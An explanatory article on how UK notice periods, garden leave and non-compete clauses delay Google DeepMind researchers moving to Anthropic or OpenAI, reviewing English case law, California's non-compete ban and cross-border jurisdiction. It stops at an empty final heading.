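# UK non-compete rules and Google DeepMind researchers leaving for American AI companies

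## How Google DeepMind staff in London leave for American AI companies

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory based in London and owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. It builds Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and it built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Some researchers leave for two Californian competitors, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A researcher who resigns from a London job to join either company may have to wait months before starting, because UK employment contracts can bar people from working for competitors for a time.

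### The three companies in London

There is no exact public count of DeepMind's London staff, but a union campaign gives a rough idea. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them at the lab, and Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office. The figure is for a proposed bargaining unit, and Google and the unions have since argued about who belongs in it.

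In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it from London, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, began running daily operations from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that this moved power away from London (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A Google spokesperson disputed that and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. The reshuffle may change who is in charge of London researchers, but it does not by itself change their employment contracts.

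Anthropic had more than 200 employees in London in April 2026, around 60 of them AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). It was planning a new office with room for about 800 people, a capacity that journalists sometimes present in headlines as a headcount. The site is in the Knowledge Quarter, the same district as DeepMind. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) adds that OpenAI had recently announced plans for its first permanent office in the city. London is one of six European locations that Anthropic (2026) listed in May, when it announced an office in Milan.

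A DeepMind researcher in London can join an American company without leaving the UK. They could resign, wait out any non-compete period, and start at Anthropic in the same part of London, or they could take a job in San Francisco. Whether moving to San Francisco would shorten the wait is a complicated legal question.

### From resignation to the first day at a competitor

Take an invented researcher who accepts an offer from Anthropic and resigns from DeepMind on 1 January. The contract sets six months' notice and a six-month non-compete clause. (These figures are for illustration.)

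The notice period comes first and runs from resignation to the end of employment, here 1 January to 30 June. Throughout it, the researcher is still a DeepMind employee, draws a salary, and owes the company ordinary loyalty, which rules out working for a rival. Some people spend their notice finishing projects and handing over work.

Other departing staff spend all or part of their notice period at home on garden leave, when they get full pay but do no work and have no access to company information. An AI lab has an obvious motive to use garden leave, since a researcher about to join a competitor would otherwise keep seeing current experiments and plans for the next model. Garden leave does not lengthen the notice period.

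The job ends on 30 June, and any post-termination restrictions, which are contract terms limiting what a person may do after leaving, take effect. The most important here is the non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Our researcher can now teach at a university or join a hospital's data team, but cannot yet join Anthropic. Salary normally stops when the job ends, unless the employer has agreed to keep paying it. The clause may be unenforceable, because an English court will uphold it only where it reasonably protects a legitimate business interest.

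Another post-termination restriction, the non-solicitation clause, bars a former employee from approaching the old employer's clients or staff, but does not delay their start at a new company. In AI research, the restriction on approaching staff is the important part. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most coveted researchers are valuable partly because they can recruit other sought-after scientists, and one major departure can set off more.

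If nothing shortens the non-compete, the researcher starts at Anthropic on the following 1 January, a year after resigning. The waiting time is the whole period from resignation to the first day of work for a competitor. Many contracts shorten it through set-off, which deducts time spent on garden leave from the non-compete. With full set-off, six months of garden leave cancel out the six-month non-compete, and the researcher can start on 1 July.

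The arithmetic fits in one line. Let N be the length of the notice period, G the part of it spent on garden leave, and C the length of the non-compete. If the employer holds the person to every term, the waiting time is N + C without set-off, and N + max(0, C − G) with it. A few invented contracts show how far the result can move:

| Notice | Garden leave | Non-compete | Set-off | Waiting time | Months of guaranteed salary |
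|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | No | 12 months | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | Yes | 6 months | 6 |
| 12 months | 12 months | None | Does not apply | 12 months | 12 |
| 3 months | None | 12 months | Yes | 15 months | 3 |

The set-off term in the last contract has no effect because the researcher worked through the notice period and had no garden leave to deduct from the non-compete period.

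Press reports often blur the difference between non-compete clauses and garden leave. In April 2025 several outlets repeated former employees' accounts of being kept out of work for up to a year. Storyboard18's *Google reportedly paying UK AI staff to do nothing* correctly defines garden leave as paid notice without work, but attributes twelve months of it to non-compete agreements. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) describes non-compete clauses of up to twelve months during which people received a salary, and calls this paid leave. TechSpot is clearer, and treats DeepMind's non-compete clauses and extended notice periods as separate things.

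A twelve-month notice period would feel much the same to someone at home on full pay as six months' notice followed by a paid six-month non-compete. The legal difference is that the person remains an employee for the whole year under the first arrangement but only for the first six months under the second. This difference has also become political, because by August 2026 the UK government was proposing what Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight* (2026) calls "radical reform" of non-compete clauses, and a law that dealt only with those clauses would leave a twelve-month notice period unchanged.

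### Three things that "slow" could mean

TechSpot describes DeepMind's non-compete clauses and extended notice periods as a tactic to limit UK staff's moves to competitors. If the tactic works, it slows researchers' moves from London to American rivals such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

"Slow" in that claim could mean delay, where people make the same moves later; deterrence, where people who would otherwise have left decide to stay; or redirection, where people still leave but choose a different employer, country or kind of work because of the terms.

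Made-up numbers help to distinguish delay, deterrence and redirection. Suppose that without any restrictions ten London researchers would leave for American rivals every month. If a twelve-month wait only delays them, the rivals receive nobody for a year and then ten people a month, as before. From then on, 120 researchers are waiting at any given time. Under deterrence, perhaps two of the ten never resign, and the flow falls to eight a month for as long as the terms last. Under redirection, all ten still resign, but three go to universities or start-ups and the rivals get seven.

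Delay should appear as a gap between a person's old job and new one, while deterrence should lower the rate at which people leave and redirection should change where they go. The three can also occur together, and when resignations are rising, delay alone can look like deterrence because the latest leavers have not yet started new jobs. A low count of DeepMind alumni at Anthropic in a single month therefore does little on its own to show which effects are present.

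It is hardest to establish whether non-competes deter staff from leaving, because people stay in jobs for many reasons. One engineer told Nolan that Google was giving some staff large retention and equity bonuses. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes a special class of stock options that vest faster than usual, which Google adopted to stop rivals from luring researchers away. These bonuses and options would reduce departures even if no contract contained a non-compete.

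It is similarly hard to tell whether a non-compete has redirected a researcher into founding a start-up. Fortune (2026) reported that David Silver, who led well-known work on game-playing AI at DeepMind, left after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. A non-compete could have influenced that choice, but a researcher who can raise that much money hardly needs one as a reason to start a company. Founding a start-up also may not avoid the restriction, because a new AI lab may itself count as a competitor, depending on how the clause defines one.

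Staff also leave for reasons unrelated to their contracts, and those reasons can change quickly. The staff who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures of 2026, including the high-profile exits in June, on aggressive recruitment by richer rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. They also described burnout. One safety researcher, Alex Turner, resigned over Google's deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. DeepMind dissolved its dedicated AlphaFold team, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*; some members left and the lab reassigned others. A rise in departures during such a year does not show that the contract terms have no effect, because the rise might have been larger or faster without them.

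### Why a few months matter

A six-month wait between jobs matters more in AI than in many industries because it can span a whole generation of products. Kahn calculated in June 2026 that Google would take about four months to get from one frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the planned release of the next, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and considered this slow. Over the same months, Anthropic released two significant updates to Claude Opus and introduced a new class of models, Mythos. Google then missed its June date, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased in August. Even at a four-month pace, a researcher who waited a year would miss three releases.

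The wait can also make the new job harder to get. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* repeats a former DeepMind employee's question: "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" If hiring managers think this way, a non-compete that formally only delays a move will prevent some moves, because the company never makes an offer. But one anonymous remark is weak evidence of this, and a company that badly wants a particular scientist may well hold the job open.

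Timing also affects what an offer is worth. In June 2026 Kahn expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares to the public within months. For a researcher who wants to own shares before then, a year's wait could remove much of the offer's appeal, unless the new employer grants the shares at signing. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a longer-term fear among some researchers that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. They may be wrong about how soon that will happen, but the belief is enough to make a year away from the field seem a bigger loss, and so to make them think harder about resigning.

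What a departing researcher knows about the next model's training may be very valuable to a rival at first but worth little a year later, when that model is out and its successor is in development. Researchers also take with them knowledge that stays useful for longer, and Axios mentions judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. The speed of the field therefore does not clearly support either side. Google can say that even a short head start is worth protecting, and a researcher can answer that secrets that lose their value within months do not justify a year-long restriction.

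## What English courts will enforce

In England and Wales a non-compete clause is void unless the employer can justify it, even if the employee signed the contract and agreed in writing that the restriction is fair. This rule, known as restraint of trade, is very old. In 1414 a plaintiff sued a dyer for breaking a promise not to practise his trade for six months. The judge thought the promise void, and said that if the plaintiff had been in court he would have gone to prison until he paid a fine to the King.

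In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd*, a Supreme Court judgment on another six-month restriction, Lord Wilson (2019) describes how later judges relaxed the rule. A total ban on such promises harmed trade, because someone who bought a shop could not stop the seller from opening another one nearby. In the *Nordenfelt* case, an arms manufacturer whose business another company had taken over had promised to stay out of gun-making anywhere in the world for 25 years, and in 1894 the House of Lords upheld his promise. Lord Macnaghten gave the rule its modern form in that case: restraints of trade are void unless they are reasonable in the interests of both parties and of the public.

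English courts protect employees from non-competes more than they protect people who sell a business. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916) the House of Lords reasoned that the buyer of a business has paid for the seller's promise not to compete, while an employer has not. An employer may protect its trade secrets and its customers, but it may not stop former employees from using their own skill, which is their property.

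### The test step by step

In *Dare International Ltd v Stephen Soliman & Anor* (2025), Mr Justice Sheldon explains in detail how judges apply the test. Two senior energy derivatives traders, Stephen Soliman and Ashley Hikmet, resigned from Dare, a London firm, to join its main rival, Onyx, at a new office in Dubai. Their contracts required twelve months' notice followed by a twelve-month non-compete, with base salary paid throughout.

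A judge first works out what the clause means. If two readings are realistic and only one makes the clause valid, the judge prefers that one. The traders argued that their clause was too wide because it would stop them from working for Onyx even as cleaners. Sheldon thought that reading too far-fetched to be what the contract meant.

The employer must then show a legitimate interest. Judges recognise confidential information, trade connections such as client relationships, and a stable, trained workforce. A wish to avoid competition from a talented person does not count.

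Finally, the employer must show that the clause goes no further than that interest reasonably requires. Judges assess this as of the date of the contract, not the resignation. They ask what reasonable people in the parties' position would have expected at that date, including any likely promotion. Ms Tillman, a recruitment consultant, signed her contract in 2003 and rose to joint global head of her company's financial services practice. When she left in 2017, the courts examined the 2003 terms because nobody had replaced them.

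A judge will find a restriction too long only if a "much less far-reaching" one would have given the employer adequate protection, so an employee can't defeat a twelve-month restriction just by showing that eleven months would have been enough.

In *Dare*, Sheldon decided that the firm needed far less than twelve months to rebuild its trade connections or replace a trader. He therefore refused to enforce the twelve-month clauses against approaching Dare's contacts and staff. But he upheld the twelve-month non-compete, the broadest restriction in the contract, because some of the firm's confidential methods would stay valuable for more than a year.

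The usual argument for allowing non-competes is that a duty of confidentiality, which would protect the same secrets and leave the person free to work, is too hard to enforce. It comes from Lord Denning in a 1977 case, *Littlewoods v Harris*, which Sheldon quotes. It is hard to say exactly which information is confidential, and very hard to prove that someone has misused what they carry in their head. Denning concluded that the only practical protection was to keep the person from joining the rival.

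That argument does not always succeed. *High Court finds six month non-compete covenant unreasonably wide* (Fuller and Larter, 2026) describes a dispute between Huws Gray, a chain of builders' merchants, and an area sales manager who left for a competitor. The judge held his non-compete clause void even though it lasted only six months. A well-drafted ban on dealing with his customers would have been enough, and the clause covered any job at the competitor, including jobs in finance or HR. It also applied in full from his first day at work, when he was on probation with a week's notice.

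### Deleting the excess

An employer whose non-compete clause is too broad can ask the judge to delete the offending words and enforce the rest. Ms Tillman had promised her former employer, Egon Zehnder, not to "engage or be concerned or interested" in a competing business for six months. The word "interested" barred her from owning even one share in a competitor, which Egon Zehnder conceded was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal refused to delete anything and held the whole clause void, but the Supreme Court deleted "or interested" and upheld the rest.

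Wilson set two conditions for deleting words from a clause. The court must be able to remove them without adding or changing any others, which lawyers call the blue pencil test, and the deletion must not make a major change to the overall effect of the restrictions. He admitted that the blue pencil test can be arbitrary. A judge can cut "in Birmingham or within 100 miles" down to "in Birmingham", but cannot do the same to "within 100 miles of Birmingham". He kept the test partly because employers write these clauses and most recruits are in no position to refuse them.

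A judge therefore cannot turn a twelve-month clause into a six-month one, because that would mean writing in a new number. An employer that asks for too long a period risks losing the whole restriction. This gives employers such as Google an incentive not to overreach, though a weak one if few employees go to court.

### Garden leave and set-off

An employer can put someone on garden leave only if it has the right to send them home. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), a bookmaker wanted to keep its senior spread-betting dealer at home for his six months' notice, but his contract had no garden leave clause. The Court of Appeal ruled that the company needed one. According to XpertHR's *Contracts of employment*, his post was specific and unique, and the company had to let him do the job as well as pay him. The Independent's *Don't be a gnome* explains that many employers had assumed they did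 not need such a clause. Without a suitable clause, an employee sent home may even be free to work for someone else, according to a summary of *William Hill Organisation Ltd v Tucker*.

Whether an employee has this right to work depends on the contract, how unusual the role is and whether the person's skills would fade without use, according to a note on a later case in New Law Journal's *Employment Law* (2008). An AI researcher could argue the last point well, since nobody can practise training a very large model at home. But judges can be sceptical. In a dispute described in Gatehouse Chambers' *Sitting in the garden may be pleasant but its no holiday*, an investment professional resisted garden leave, and the judge thought he would have more time than usual to keep up with the markets.

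An express garden leave clause removes most of this uncertainty, but courts still limit its enforcement. Addleshaw Goddard's *Garden leave a weapon in the hands of employers* explains that judges will hold someone to garden leave only for as long as the employer's legitimate interests require, and not at all if the new job is unrelated to the old employer's business. A very long notice period is therefore open to some of the same objections as a very long non-compete.

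English law does not require employers to offer set-off. Suppose a researcher with a six-month non-compete resigns on 1 January and spends the full three months' notice on garden leave. The total wait is nine months without set-off and six months with it. If the non-compete is void, the researcher can start on 1 April.

The wording of a set-off term can change how long a researcher has to wait. Dare's contract deducted only garden leave that came "immediately" before employment ended. Sheldon read this literally, so the firm could send someone home for most of their notice, call them back for the last few weeks and deduct nothing. Under that wording, a researcher who spent January and February at home and March at work would face the full nine-month wait.

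A judge can still refuse to enforce a valid clause when the employer has already had the protection it contracted for. Soliman was ill throughout his notice period and did no work for Dare or Onyx. After Dare ended his employment early, he promised the court to keep to the restriction until it ruled. By February 2025 he had been out of the market for more than fourteen months, and Sheldon refused to keep him out longer. Hikmet's contract had the same restrictions, but he had pretended to be ill, passed confidential information to Onyx and begun preparing for his new job. Sheldon enforced his non-compete in full and added a month to cancel the head start, which kept him from joining Onyx until 11 August 2025, almost eighteen months after he resigned.

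### Interim injunctions

A restriction can expire before a case reaches trial, so employers usually begin by asking for an interim injunction. At that stage the judge normally asks only whether there is a serious question to be tried, then weighs the harm each side might suffer. If the interim ruling would in practice end the dispute, the judge looks more closely at who is likely to win.

*Tillman* shows how much can depend on this early ruling. Ms Tillman's job ended on 30 January 2017, and she wanted to start at a competitor on 1 May. She agreed to wait for the court's decision, and on 23 May the High Court granted an injunction. The Court of Appeal lifted it on 21 July, nine days before the restriction was due to expire. The Supreme Court formally restored the injunction two years later, when it could no longer affect where she worked.

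An employee can also lose an interim hearing and then win the case. Chambers' *Victory in the High Court*, an account sympathetic to the employee, reports that the tailoring company Tom James won an interim injunction against a former tailor, Max Potter, on 10 July 2025. In November the High Court ruled that the company could not enforce his twelve-month non-compete. Huws Gray also won an interim injunction before losing at trial, and Solicitors Journal's *Huws Gray v Gentleman* notes that the six months had passed by the time of the judgment. Egon Zehnder had to promise to compensate Ms Tillman if it turned out not to be entitled to its injunction. Such a promise covers lost pay, but it would not restore a researcher's place on the team building a new model.

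The High Court can act quickly. The garden leave dispute that Gatehouse Chambers describes went from resignation in August to judgment in November, and Dare's claim took about seven months. With a six-month clause, the interim ruling will often settle the dispute, while a twelve-month clause leaves more time to hold a trial before the restriction ends.

Many employees never contest these clauses in court. In 1913 Lord Moulton wrote that the real force behind them was "the terror and expense of litigation", and Wilson thought in 2019 that most employees were still in no position to defend a claim. A rich new employer can change this. Onyx agreed to cover Soliman's legal costs and any award against him, and he admitted that a later extension of the deal relieved some of the stress. Anthropic or OpenAI could presumably afford to do the same for a researcher they badly wanted.

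### *Jump Trading v Couture*

The closest comparison to a departing AI researcher is Damien Couture, a quantitative researcher in algorithmic trading at Jump Trading's London office. He gave twelve months' notice in March 2022, and Jump immediately put him on garden leave. His contract also contained a non-compete of up to twelve months, and Jump had 20 business days from his notice to choose the length. It chose the full twelve months, which would begin only when his garden leave ended, so he faced a two-year wait.

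Couture planned to join a rival, Verition, which had legal advice that the clause was unenforceable. According to Mondaq's *No interim injunction to enforce covenant where unreasonable delay*, he told Jump of his plans in July 2022, and the two sides negotiated until November. He then made clear that he would start in April 2023 and would spend at least his first year writing software, not trading. Jump waited about four months after that before going to court. The High Court refused an interim injunction because of this delay, which it called "stark".

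The judge did not find the clause void, for reasons set out in *Murky and unchartered waters* by Berry and Francis. Both are barristers at Littleton, whose members, including Berry, acted in the case. The judge saw considerable force in the objection that nobody can assess, at the date of the contract, a length the employer will pick later. He also accepted that the uncertainty might intimidate employees. But he thought it at least arguable that the clause was reasonable, because it had a twelve-month maximum and the employee would soon learn the actual length. BDBF's *Unusual and onerous non-compete restriction is potentially enforceable* stresses that he took this view even though Couture had already spent twelve months on garden leave.

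In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Simler suggested that such a clause might be little different from an ordinary twelve-month one, since any employer can choose to enforce less than the full period. Berry and Francis disagree. They argue that someone with an ordinary clause knows what will apply unless the employer relents, whereas Couture could not know before resigning whether he would face any restriction. They add that a new employer might hesitate to make an offer to someone whose start date it couldn't predict. They have a point, although a cautious employee would plan for the full twelve months under either clause.

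The case went to trial in November 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Quant Rivals Trade Blows Over Star UK Trader and Strategies* (2023) reported that Jump accused Couture of working for Verition during his garden leave. The parties settled before the trial finished, so no judge decided whether the clause was valid. The case is evidence that a judge may let a claim for a two-year wait go to trial, but it does not establish that such a wait is lawful.

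### How the test would apply to an AI researcher

None of these cases concerned DeepMind, whose former staff describe restrictions of up to a year. A ruling on one DeepMind contract would not settle whether others are enforceable, because the result depends on the person's role, the wording of the clause and what the parties expected when they signed. The trading cases are still a fair guide, since trading firms also rely on unpublished methods that a few highly paid people know well.

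If a researcher who helped train Gemini resigned to join Anthropic, Google could probably claim protection for the design of an unreleased model, its training data mix, the results of unpublished experiments and plans for future products. It could not claim protection for the researcher's general ability to design experiments or find the fault in a failing training run, even if they learned all of it at Google and it would be very useful to Anthropic.

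According to Bloomberg's *Jump Trading Star Quant Can't Hold Secret Code in His Head* (2023), Couture's lawyers argued that nobody could remember millions of lines of code and take them to a rival. The same argument about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, would not help an AI researcher much, because a secret does not have to be something a person can recite. Sheldon relied on a 1965 case about an employee who could not remember the details of a process but would recall roughly what the problem was, which experiments people had tried and whether they had worked. AI researchers leave with a lot of this kind of knowledge, and a rival that learns an expensive approach has already failed can avoid paying to try it.

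Judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing is the most difficult category, because it looks like personal skill but may come partly from having seen Google's unpublished results. On Denning's reasoning, the harder it is to separate secrets from skill, the stronger the employer's case for keeping the researcher away from rivals altogether. The researcher could reply that this reasoning would justify a non-compete for almost everyone in a laboratory. Judges sometimes reject employers' claims of this type for lack of substance. In the Huws Gray case, the judge called the supposed threat from the manager's knowledge of prices "baseless".

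If Google did have secrets to protect, the next question would be how long they last. In *Dare*, the positions held by the traders' desks changed every day, and much of that information would be out of date well within a year. But the firm's pricing formulas were fairly stable, and it would have needed at least twelve months to replace some of its trading tools. An AI laboratory's secrets probably vary as much in how long they last, so Google would need evidence about the particular researcher's work, and neither side could rely on general claims about the pace of AI. Because courts judge the clause as of the date of the contract, someone who signed in 2018 would be arguing about how the field looked then.

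Seniority also matters. Dare gave its junior traders six-month restrictions, and Sheldon accepted that senior traders were better able to understand, remember and use what they had seen. By the same logic, a twelve-month clause is easier to defend for the leader of a model-training team than for a recent graduate.

A clause might also fail because it covers too many employers. Google competes in advertising, phones, cloud computing and much else, so a ban on joining any competitor of any part of the group would rule out many jobs where a DeepMind researcher's secrets are irrelevant. Ms Tillman's clause avoided this problem by covering only competitors of the businesses with which she had been materially concerned in her last twelve months of employment.

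Someone who takes files can also face restrictions that their contract does not contain. Maitland Chambers' *Expert evidence ordered in corporate espionage case* describes a claim by the hedge fund G-Research against a Mr Allain for allegedly taking confidential information. G-Research asked the High Court to impose a long non-compete as a remedy. Allain argued in his defence that this would leave the fund better off than if he had done nothing wrong. The court scheduled the trial for February 2026.

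## Whether a move to California ends the restriction

A non-compete clause that is valid in London can be void in San Francisco, because California has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. Some DeepMind staff have considered moving there to avoid the restriction. Whether this would work depends on which court hears the dispute and what it can do to someone who has left the UK.

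### California's rule

California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids a contract to the extent that it stops anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. California has no equivalent of the English test of reasonableness. In *Edwards v Arthur Andersen* (2008), its Supreme Court ruled that even a narrow non-compete is invalid unless it falls within a statutory exception, and the exceptions mainly concern people who sell a company or leave a partnership. Legislators later wrote that ruling into section 16600. Employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets.

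The rule already protected some people who had signed contracts elsewhere. The Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Ronald Guadagno v. Argano Ultimate Holdings, LLC, et al* (2026) describes a 1998 case in which a Californian company recruited a consultant from Maryland. Her old contract contained a non-compete and specified Maryland law, but a California appeal court applied California law anyway.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) added section 16600.5, which took effect in January 2024 and makes void non-compete clauses unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the worker can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees. The text does not limit this to contracts from other American states, but the bill's findings refer to a national market for talent, and legislators probably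 were not thinking of UK contracts.

American courts disagree about how far the section reaches. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, worked in New York under a non-compete that chose Massachusetts law. In the days before he resigned to join a Californian competitor, he allegedly rented a flat in California, bought a car and registered to vote there. He sued in California on the day he resigned. DraftKings sued in Massachusetts a few days later and won an injunction, which a federal appeal court upheld. *California's Noncompete Ban Getting Sidestepped in Court Rulings* (Smith, Mufson and DiGennaro, 2025) reports that the trial judge saw only a minimal connection with California. Suing first did not help Hermalyn much because his California case stalled in procedural disputes, as Sheppard Mullin's *Calif. Out-Of-State Noncompete Ban Faces Several Hurdles* explains.

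Two later decisions favoured employees. Lisa Carrandi signed a non-compete in Georgia, moved to California while working for the same company, and then left for a competitor. In August 2025 a federal appeal court revived her claim that the company had broken California law by trying to enforce the clause. Foley & Lardner's *Did the Eleventh Circuit Just Open the Door to Potential Extraterritorial Application* notes that the court sent the question of whether California law applied back to the trial judge.

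In June 2026, a North Carolina court held a local biotechnology company, BioSkryb, liable under section 16600.5 for trying to enforce non-solicitation clauses against a co-founder, and ruled that the section applies outside California. But BioSkryb's contracts specified California law, according to Trading Secrets' *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026). A London employment contract is unlikely to do that.

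Employers may also have a constitutional argument against the section. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* suggests that it could unduly burden trade between states. Smith and her co-authors wrote in May 2025 that no employer from outside California had yet brought that challenge.

### The federal ban that never took effect

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a national competition regulator, adopted a US ban on non-competes in 2024, but it never took effect. The ban was due to start in September, and a federal court in Texas blocked it in August, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. News articles sometimes state mistakenly that the United States banned non-competes that year.

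The FTC appealed, but its leadership changed with the presidency. The new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected that the rule would have cancelled thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states (*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In September 2025 the FTC voted three to one to drop its appeals. It removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026, after courts had found that the rule was arbitrary and exceeded the agency's powers (Orrick, 2026). The FTC can still act against individual employers, but state law otherwise governs non-competes, and California's ban was never in doubt.

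### Which court would hear the case

If a researcher resigns from DeepMind in London to join OpenAI in San Francisco but still lives in London when Google sues, the English courts clearly have jurisdiction. Under a 1982 Act, as amended for Brexit, an employer may sue an employee domiciled in the UK only in the part of the UK where the employee is domiciled.

"Domiciled" here means living in the UK with a substantial connection to it, which a court presumes after three months' residence. The High Court considered the question in *Robert Gagliardi v Evolution Capital Management LLC* (2023), a bonus dispute between a Nevada investment firm and an American who had lived in London since 2012. The firm argued that he had been planning to move back to the United States. Mr Justice Foxton looked at where he was living when the proceedings began, and vague plans to relocate did not change the result.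 A researcher who has signed a lease in San Francisco but is still serving their notice in London would probably also count as domiciled in England.

Google would therefore have a good reason to sue during the notice period, if it knew where the researcher was going. It could still sue someone who had already settled in California, though this would be harder. The 1982 Act would no longer require Google to sue in England, but Google could ask an English judge for permission to serve the claim abroad. A contract under English law for work done in London would be a strong reason to grant permission.

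### An engineer on his way to Tesla

The closest English precedent also involved a Californian company. Pierre Pellerey designed electric motors for vacuum cleaners at Dyson in Wiltshire. In March 2015 he accepted a job in California with the carmaker Tesla, on condition that he could get a visa. While he waited, Dyson assigned him to a secret electric car project, and he did not mention the Tesla offer. When the visa looked unlikely, Tesla offered him a job in Europe instead, and he resigned from Dyson.

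In *Dyson Technology Ltd v Pellerey* (2015), Mr Justice Snowden of the High Court enforced a twelve-month non-compete that applied worldwide. Dyson sold its products in 65 countries, and a rival could use its secrets to make competing products no matter where Pellerey worked. Snowden accepted that Pellerey was honest, but thought he might disclose something by accident. Pellerey had already given Tesla the speed and efficiency of an unreleased vacuum motor, in written answers that he expected Elon Musk to read. Birkett Long's *Enforcing restrictive covenants* (2022) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the injunction.

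Google could make the same argument about a Gemini researcher, since a training method is as useful in San Francisco as in London. But Pellerey's new job was in Europe by the time he resigned, so the case did not test what an English court could do about someone already working in California. A hurried departure might count against the researcher, because Snowden quoted an old principle that an attempt to evade the court's jurisdiction is a reason to grant an injunction.

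### What an English injunction could do in San Francisco

An English injunction binds a person wherever they are. Someone who breached one by starting work at OpenAI would be in contempt of court, and an English judge could fine them, seize their property in England, or imprison them if they returned. That threat is serious for anyone who owns a home in London or hopes to come back, but weaker for someone with no remaining ties to England.

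To stop the person from working in San Francisco, Google would need a Californian court to recognise the English order. The US Constitution requires states to respect one another's final judgments, but not those of foreign countries. California's statute on foreign judgments covers only orders to pay money, so recognition of an injunction would be up to the judge. Granting it would mean overriding the state's firm policy against non-competes. The judge seems very likely to refuse, although none of the leading cases on section 16600.5 involves an English contract.

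A London researcher who moves to California might be better placed than Hermalyn, because Hermalyn's injunction came from an American federal court, whose orders bind people throughout the country.

Google would also take a risk by suing in London, because the researcher could bring a claim in California under section 16600.5, arguing that the English lawsuit was itself an unlawful attempt to enforce a void clause. Google could not ignore such a claim, as a British employer with no business in California might, but it might argue that the responsible company was a British subsidiary outside the Californian court's jurisdiction.

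### Attempts to block the other side's lawsuit

If there are cases in both countries, each side might ask its preferred court for an anti-suit injunction, which orders the opponent to stop litigating elsewhere. English judges have granted several to employees. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Samengo-Turner v J & H Marsh & McLennan (Services) Limited* (2007) describes London staff whose employer's group could reclaim their bonuses if they joined a competitor. The bonus agreements gave New York courts jurisdiction over disputes, and the group sued there. The Court of Appeal ordered the group to stop, because a European regulation gave the staff a right to be sued only in England.

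In *Petter v EMC* (2015), an American parent company brought non-compete proceedings in Massachusetts against a UK-based employee of its subsidiary. The Court of Appeal blocked those too, as Faegre Drinker's *Court of Appeal Grants Anti-Suit Injunction* (2015) reports. Lord Justice Vos followed the earlier decision with evident doubts, because it forced EMC either to give up a contractual right to sue in Massachusetts or to disobey an English court. While the judges were considering their decision, EMC asked the Massachusetts court to stop Petter from continuing in England, according to RPC's *The effectiveness of a US exclusive jurisdiction clause*. The 1982 Act preserved the employee's right after Brexit, and in *Gagliardi* Foxton enforced it against a New York claim, while acknowledging that it was controversial.

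These decisions would protect a London researcher if Alphabet sued in America to recover shares after a move to Anthropic. They would not help Google stop a researcher's own lawsuit in California, because the right to be sued at home belongs to the employee. Google would need another ground, such as a contract term requiring all disputes to go to the English courts, or proof that the Californian claim was oppressive.

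Whether a judge would accept either ground is untested. Raphael complains in *Do As You Would Be Done By* that English judges enforce English forum clauses even against foreign public policy, yet override foreign forum clauses to enforce English policy. This tendency could favour Google, although employment law also limits the effect of a forum clause on an employee. Šaranović (2026) argues in *Rethinking the scope of anti-suit injunctions* that judges should also consider whether England has legitimate authority over the matter, given the foreign interests at stake. That approach would make it hard to justify stopping a California resident from suing in California over a job there.

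California's judges are reluctant to block lawsuits filed elsewhere. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court overturned an order barring a company from pursuing a non-compete case in Minnesota, even though California might have considered the clause void. The Santa Barbara Superior Court followed that reasoning in a tentative ruling for a hearing in May 2026. It declined to block a Texas claim against a man who had always worked in California, though it accepted that his restrictions were probably unenforceable at least in part. A DeepMind researcher could not count on a California court to block a case in London, and lawsuits in the two places might well continue side by side and end in opposite results.

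### The new employer's risk

Google could also sue the company that hired the researcher. Knowingly inducing someone to break a contract is a civil wrong in English law. Joining a competitor does not breach a void non-compete, and a company that honestly relied on legal advice that the clause was void may have a defence. But after a letter from Google's lawyers, the company could hardly claim not to have known about the clause. It may learn of the clause even sooner from the researcher, since Pellerey's contract required him to inform any prospective employer of his restrictions, and Snowden thought such terms reasonable.

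This threat is easier to carry out against a company with a London office. Anthropic has staff and property in England, and an English court can enforce an award of damages against a company's assets there. A competitor with no British presence would be less exposed. Google would still have to sue the right company, since the Californian parent might do all the recruiting while a separate British subsidiary ran the office.

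Dyson sued only Pellerey, and Tesla agreed to cover his legal costs, as Onyx did for the trader Stephen Soliman. An injunction would still bind a researcher whose new employer covered the legal costs, and the employer could avoid the dispute by waiting until the restriction ended.

### Three routes to an American competitor

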